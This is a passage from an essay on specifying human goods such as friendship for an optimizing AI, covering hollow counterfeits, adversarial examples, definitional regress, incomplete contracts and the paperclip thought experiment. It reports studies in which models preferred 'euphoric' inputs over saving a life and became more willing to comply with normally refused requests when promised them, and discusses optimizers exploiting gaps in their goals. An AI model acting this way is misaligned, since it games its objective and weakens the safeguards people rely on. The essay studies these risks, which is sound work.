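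Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the replies, and judges from two other companies ranked the models almost identically. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered the messages itself, it failed 30.8 per cent of the checks, which shows that a model can be able to apply a standard without being disposed to follow it. The failures aren't evidence of indifference or bad faith, because the researchers gave the rules to the judge and not to the models that were replying.

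The failure rates also overstate how often models behave this way in general, because the researchers chose messages that had led older models into violations. A model that passed every check would only have stopped presenting itself as a friend, which would not make it one.

### Optimizing against a learned concept

The engineer might now use a model to judge the system's work, and reward the system whenever the model classifies something as a friendship. The danger, already seen with reward models, is that hard optimization finds cases the model misclassifies.

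The clearest examples come from image recognition. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but someone can adjust the pixels so that people still see an apple with faint noise while the classifier confidently labels it a toaster. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, trying to make an image as apple-like as possible by the classifier's standard also leads away from what people would call an apple. The classifier had learned something that matches the human concept on natural images but differs from it on images optimized to get a particular label.

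The essay also describes a partial remedy from Stanislav Fort and a colleague, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers about each image at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people can recognise, such as giving an elephant green skin and spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. A similar test for friendship might require the same verdict over an evening, over a year and in a crisis where the friend has nothing to gain. Natasha might have failed the crisis part, though a system that knew about the test could prepare for it.

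A 2026 study, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, applied this kind of optimization to models' preferences. Researchers repeatedly made models choose between two options, then used the choices to produce text and images, which they call "euphorics", that the models preferred as strongly as possible. One euphoric text describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and "good friends laughing and smiling with me". In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life. According to the center's newsletter, *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, they also preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

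The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. Models that saw them also reported greater well-being and wrote more cheerfully, although the researchers had optimized the images only to be chosen. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in another experiment, models given repeated choices came to mostly pick the option that delivered a euphoric. When promised more euphorics, they also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

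These researchers were optimizing for what models prefer for themselves, not what models think is good for people, so the study is only indirect evidence about the engineer's plan. It doesn't show that models feel anything, but it does show that an image can satisfy a model's preferences, and get a happy description from it, without containing any of the things described. An engineer who checked the first measure against the other two would have found that they agreed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes agreement between measures as one test of whether a model really has a welfare-like state. That may be a reasonable test of the model's state, but it can't show that the image contains what the model describes.

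It is unclear whether concepts such as "good" would separate in the same way. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that some people see models like Claude Opus 3 as evidence that training finds a general concept of goodness. If it does, a model's judgement may stay reliable under pressure. If the model's concept only partly matches the human one, its judgement may seem sound until a strong optimizer relies on it.

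### What the data leave out

More examples would be of limited help, partly because people have written little about perfect counterfeits. Before chatbots, the many true stories about friends never had to mention that both friends were capable of caring about each other. A model trained on these stories could therefore learn to associate friendship with good conversation as easily as with concern for another person. Novels about con artists help, but they rarely depict a perfect counterfeit because the con artist usually gives himself away.

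People also disagree more about unusual cases. In Schröder and colleagues' data, ratings varied more for the reworded version in 28 of the 30 pairs. The average rating for campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners was mildly negative, but people held strong views on both sides. Danaher and Helton disagree about whether a machine can be a friend, although both know what a chatbot is, and a model trained on their work has learned both answers. Reporting the more common answer would not establish where the boundary of friendship lies.

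*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of models that judge chatbot replies, suggests that models differ from people mainly in their overall evaluations. The majority of models agreed with the majority of people in 54 of 55 comparisons of particular attributes, but in only 13 of 22 cases about which reply was better overall. People themselves often disagreed in most of these 22 cases. In one about leftover bananas, for example, they agreed completely about the replies' attributes but not about which reply was better. Similarly, a model might learn to tell whether a companion remembers birthdays long before it can judge whether the relationship is worth having.

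Raters can also agree and be wrong, like the people who thought a robotic hand had grasped a ball. Huang and colleagues found a milder example when they tested whether their rewritten messages seemed natural. They showed seven people pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten by a model, and asked which was real. When the rewrite had passed a filter for naturalness, the raters picked the real message only 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the engineer asked such raters which of two companions cared about them, their answers might train the system to produce better counterfeits.

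### Extending a concept by reasoning

A defender of learned concepts can reply that people face the same limits. Nobody's childhood examples of friendship included chatbots, yet Helton and Lott and Hasselberger reached conclusions about them by asking what friendship is for and comparing chatbots with cars, camels and heartless vets. A model that can reason could do the same, and might do it more thoroughly than most people.

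This seems right, and it means that a model's concept can cover cases its data doesn't. So far, however, extra reasoning has had only modest effects in these experiments. It helped GPT-5.4 agree with people about typical events, but for most of the models Nunes and colleagues tested, more reasoning effort made no detectable difference to how they applied rules. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to 10,000 tokens (roughly, words) to think before it replied, its failure rate stayed at about 31 per cent, so a failure to work something out was presumably not the problem.

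Reasoning also needs premises. Helton starts from the premise that friends must care about each other, and someone who starts from Danaher's view that performance is all anyone ever has to go on will reach a different conclusion. A computer can check whether each conclusion follows, but it can't determine which premise to prefer. And if Waismann is right about open texture, past use of "friend" may leave some cases undecided, so people would have to decide them because there is no answer to discover. A model that reasoned perfectly could then explain the options, but if it applied its own answer, it would be making the decision for people.

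Some researchers want AI systems to learn "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, not just which options they choose. Suppose a user keeps going back to a chatbot that always agrees with her. Her choices suggest that she values agreement, but if asked what she wants from a friend, she might say she wants someone who will tell her when she is making a mistake. A companion designed around that answer would point out her mistakes, or encourage her to talk to a friend or relative who would.

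People's reasons are better data than their choices because one reason, such as why Natasha was not Ivor's friend, applies to many cases. Asking people for their reasons may also help them notice when a score has replaced their original goal, as it had for the travellers who skipped dinner to reach their step count.

But people give reasons with familiar cases in mind, so the reasons can have the same gaps as the examples. Someone who says that a good friend "really listens" has probably never had to add that the listener should be capable of caring what she says. The engineer's chatbot, which listens at any hour and remembers every word, could fit her description without being able to care.

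## Does the omission problem return inside each item?

Critics who raise the omission objection look for a good that a list has left out. Suppose a list theorist satisfies them with a list of eight goods that nobody can add to. The engineer still has to define each of the eight, and most of the definitions tried so far have left something out as well. This suggests an argument that even a complete list would not be enough:

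1. Each item on the list is good for a person only under certain conditions. Friendship, for example, requires that friends care about each other.
2. Any finite statement of these conditions leaves some of them out.
3. A powerful optimizer that works from the statement will produce things that meet the stated conditions but lack the omitted ones, whenever such things are easier to produce.
4. So even if no good is missing from the list, an optimizer can satisfy the list with hollow instances.

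An engineer who spots an omission can add a condition, but the new condition needs a definition too. "Care", for instance, could mean having warm feelings toward someone or valuing them for their own sake. The same argument then applies to the definition of care, creating a regress.

The first premise is hard to deny for friendship, knowledge and play, though a hedonist will say that pleasure is good whatever its source. The second rests mostly on open texture, which Margalit's *Open Texture* attributes to people's inability to imagine every possible situation. But this shows only that some cases will remain undecided, and those cases may not matter. A definition of friendship might leave it unclear whether two minds sharing one body could be friends, but an optimizer would have little reason to exploit that. The second premise also applies mainly to neutral definitions, because an evaluative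 definition may omit nothing, though it leaves someone to judge what is good. The third premise holds only where a system can satisfy the stated conditions without satisfying the omitted one.

The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about risk. A definition of manageable length will probably leave out something important, and a strong optimizer will probably find the omission.

### Forty conditions

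Suppose the engineer has a 98 per cent chance of capturing each of the eight items correctly. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. Now suppose that each item has five necessary conditions, and that the engineer has the same 98 per cent chance of getting each condition right. The chance of getting all forty conditions right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If each condition depended on five more, there would be 200, and the chance would fall below 2 per cent. To get back to 85 per cent with forty conditions, the engineer would need a 99.6 per cent chance of getting each one right.

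Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the calculation assumes that they are independent, so that getting one condition right makes the others no more likely to be right. That assumption is doubtful, because an engineer who understands that friends value each other for their own sake will probably also see that they want to benefit each other. If the engineer always got the five conditions of each item either all right or all wrong, the figure would return to 85 per cent, and if the same were true of all forty conditions, it would be 98 per cent. Mistakes could also occur together less often than the calculation assumes, perhaps because attention to one condition takes attention from another. If no two mistakes ever occurred together, the figure would be 20 per cent.

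The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins everything. If the eight items are instead equally valuable and their values add up, the average result depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads.

| What one wrong condition costs | Average share of the full value |
|---|---|
| Everything | 45% |
| The whole of its own item | 90% |
| One fifth of its own item | 98% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a condition such as mutual care, since a person with no real friends can still have knowledge and play.

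However, these averages assume that mistakes are accidental and don't affect where resources go, whereas an optimizer moves resources towards them. Suppose a gap in the definition of friendship lets the system produce hollow friendships with a tenth of the resources that anything else on the list needs. If the system simply adds up the scores for the eight items, it will put everything into hollow friendships, and people will lose the other seven goods too. If each item has a maximum score, the system will reach the maximum for friendship with few resources and put the rest into the other seven, so only one eighth of the value is lost. An engineer who doubts the definitions therefore has good reason to cap the scores, even without knowing which definition is wrong.

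### Missing goods and hollow goods

If friendship is missing from the list, the system has no reason to provide any, and people will probably notice. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, argues that people often see the value of a good when they lose it. Healthy people rarely rejoice in their health, for example, and free people may make little use of their freedom. The end of a friendship can likewise leave an "existential void". People who felt this void would have grounds to complain that the list was incomplete.

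A hollow good takes the place of the real one, so the person may never notice a lack. Someone who spends their evenings with a chatbot as old friends drift away might never feel lonely. The system's records would also show plenty of friendship, whereas a missing good has no records.

An experiment with AI agents offers a rough parallel. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important details from tasks that agents could do, such as office work and fixing software. They either deleted a detail or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deletion could leave a gap that an agent might notice and ask about.

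Some deletions still left a complete instruction. If someone deletes the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", the result is an instruction to find all users, which an agent can carry out without any sign that something is wrong. Pu and colleagues excluded 18 of 233 altered office tasks because they had become new tasks of this kind. Similarly, a definition of friendship that omits the condition of care is a complete instruction to produce something other than friendship.

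The contrast between the two levels has exceptions. People who have never known a good may not miss it, and some hollow instances are obvious, since anyone can see that 55 hours of clicking are dull. Lacking a good may also be a greater loss than having a hollow instance of it, since a poor friendship is usually better than none. But critics can find a missing good by comparing a life that has it with one that doesn't, as Fletcher recommends, while to find a hollow one they must first notice that a life containing it differs from a life with the real good.

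### A criterion and an instruction

A list theorist may reply that none of this concerns the theory. Fletcher thinks that what anyone should do about people who don't care for an item on the list is a separate question, which every theory of well-being leaves open. What to tell a machine is presumably a separate question too.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* draws the same distinction for a different theory, that what is right depends on what people would decide if, for example, they knew more. The page covers only this theory of value and refers readers elsewhere for the related proposal about what an advanced AI should be built to do. Someone could accept the theory but reject the proposal because nobody knows how to carry it out safely.

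A criterion of a good life only has to be true, while an instruction has to work for whoever or whatever follows it. "Arsenic is poisonous" was true before anyone could say what arsenic was, and "friendship is good for people" can be true even if nobody ever defines friendship. The reply is therefore a complete answer to anyone who offers the regress as a refutation of objective list theories, but it doesn't help the engineer, who needs an instruction.

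Criteria can also become targets. A charity might at first use the list only to judge how the people it serves are doing. If its funding comes to depend on the results, its staff will start working towards whatever the charity measures.

### Would an explanation fix the boundary?

The second premise depends on treating a definition as a list of conditions that somebody has to think of one by one. But a single condition can settle any number of cases, as "divisible by two" settles which whole numbers are even. If someone could identify the feature that makes friendship good, anything without it would fail to qualify, including counterfeits nobody has yet imagined.

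Philosophers who exempt gold and other natural kinds from open texture have a similar hope, but Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things for different purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, and biologists group them with oranges. A list theorist at least has a definite purpose, to identify what is good for people.

Reichlin's explanation is that the goods on the list are all desirable, and he gives five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a good to be desirable. Most people want it most of the time. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it before. The satisfaction it brings lasts. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it, and they miss it deeply when it is gone. Reichlin argues that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet all five conditions.

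These conditions may be a reasonable test of which goods belong on the list, but they are poor at identifying genuine instances of those goods. A sufficiently good chatbot companion could meet all of them. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial already missed a chatbot more while liking it less. Reichlin does care about authenticity. He says that someone being belittled would have reason to think that a friend who kept silent was only pretending to be one. But this concern comes from an understanding of friendship that the five conditions don't contain. Reichlin also says that collecting stamps can be an achievement but counting blades of grass can't, because a goal needs "a recognizable place in human life". That phrase serves the same purpose as "significant" and is no easier to define.

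An explanation based on mutual care does better, since it excludes both Natasha and the chatbot. It moves the regress from friendship to care, but this is progress, because whether a new companion can care about anyone is a more definite question than whether it is a friend, even if nobody can answer it yet. If each further explanation leaves fewer important cases in doubt, the remaining errors may eventually become small everywhere, and the 2ε bound would then make them harmless even if the regress never ends. Nobody has shown that any explanation of these goods gets that far. For knowledge, Hurka's explanation in terms of generality led back to a judgement about which kinds of truth are worth distinguishing.

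### Even paperclips need interpreting

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks the problem is so widespread that any very capable system would have to solve it. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) discusses Bostrom's example of a system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen calls the system's goal "radically underspecified". It leaves open whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap in use. It also leaves open whether clips count if they are exactly like those on an office desk but can never hold any paper, because the system has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, into more clips.

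A paperclip with no chance of being useful is a hollow paperclip. Petersen points out that a system built to make paperclips would be much less threatening if a clip had to have some chance of being useful. Showing the system a clip and asking for more things like it wouldn't specify what counts as a paperclip, because something can be like a paperclip in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

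Petersen concludes that a system has to learn any fairly complex goal. This raises a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a system changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that a system can make a vague goal more specific by looking for the version that best coheres with its other aims and beliefs, much as people work out what they mean by a happy life.

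He then argues that a coherent system would treat its future versions as continuing a single project. Software is so easy to copy and alter that no sharp line would separate a later version from a descendant. The project would also extend back to the people who started it, and since they wanted paperclips for holding paper, the system would make useful ones. Their goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the system would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

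If he is right, the same system would ask why the engineer wanted people to have friends, and would repair the definition of friendship instead of exploiting it. The regress would continue but be harmless. But Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them together are much less so. Six independent steps with a probability of 0.82 each would give the same figure.

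The doubtful part is which way the system would interpret its goal. It has to decide whether tiny clips count, but it could decide that they do and still be perfectly coherent. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim at as much suffering as possible. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to state exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. A system with such a goal might have nothing to interpret, and he admits that "we would still be in serious trouble". The engineer's proxies fall under this exception, because minutes of conversation and numbers of facts recalled need very little interpretation.

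According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a public debate that a machine smarter than humans in all respects would understand why people had asked it to fix climate change, and so wouldn't misread the request as a reason to eliminate them. She is probably right about what it would understand, but that makes the regress harmless only if the system, unlike Natasha, also cares about what it understands.

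### How people fill the gaps in contracts

People depend on interpretation whenever they make an agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that complete contracts are routinely impossible. People can't foresee everything, and even what they can foresee may cost too much to write down or be too hard for a court to verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

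"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot and a worker who each have to move boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and neither the robot's goal nor the worker's contract mentions it. The robot knocks the vase over, while the worker walks around it. Law and custom add an implied term to her contract that she should avoid such damage, and if she ignores it she may feel ashamed, lose her reputation or have to pay for the vase.

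Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need support from outside the goal in the same way. They think the system would need to be able to consult the norms of the people around it, because writing a community's norms into it would be "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". For example, whether breaking the vase is acceptable may depend on whether the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, or whether the vase is sacred.

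This moves the regress from the definition to institutions and customs. For the worker it usually ends there, because a court or an employer will decide what she owes. Custom would also settle many questions about friendship, since nobody has to write down that friends don't rob each other. But it has not yet settled whether a chatbot can be a friend. A system that spent years supplying people with chatbots might also change the customs it was supposed to consult.

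### Leaving people to judge

The engineer could also have the system supply free time, cheap transport and pleasant places to meet, rather than friendship and play themselves. People would then find their own friends and games. They do this without defining friendship or play, so the system would have no definition to exploit.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support this restraint with a result from economics that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for their pupils' test scores, because the rewards draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a system that isn't rewarded for hours of companionship has less reason to replace friends with something that talks for longer.

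This makes the regress harmless as long as people's verdicts don't become the system's target, since a convincing counterfeit could win those too.

A more cautious system could ask people before filling a gap. In one set of Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the original tasks but only 39 per cent when two details were missing. When it could ask questions, it completed 81 per cent. The drop was partly due to the researchers deliberately including many altered tasks that agents had failed. Recovering the missing details was also easier than it would be with friendship, because the "user" was a language model that had those details and could answer every relevant question. A person trying a new kind of companion may not know which of its features matter until someone asks whether they would still want it if it couldn't care about them.

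People can also judge wrongly, as Ivor did for years. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that the difficulty would be much greater with a system as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. In a series of imaginary memoirs, humans try to serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this and couldn't understand it if told. In another, the humans may only give the ants information, and colonies die of a fungus because nobody can explain infectious disease to an ant.

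In the memoir closest to the engineer's plan, the ant hill is sacred, so humans guard the ants against meteorites and volcanoes but never alter a hill. Conitzer allows that some people might find this acceptable. But the ants miss out on anything they might have wanted that required a slightly different hill, and it may be impossible to separate what is protected from everything else. Both problems arise for friendship. A system that never interferes with friendships can do little for someone who has none, and changes to housing or working hours affect friendships even if nobody intends it. The comparison with ants is extreme, though, because people can understand what a chatbot lacks if someone tells them. A system only somewhat more capable than they are could therefore help them judge.

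Companies may not want to help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. It therefore proposes aligning institutions as well as AI with what people value, without imposing one vision of a flourishing life. Requiring AI companions to make clear that they are software would be a modest step of this kind, because it informs people and leaves the judgment to them. It would protect people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but do little for those who know what it is and have stopped looking for other company.
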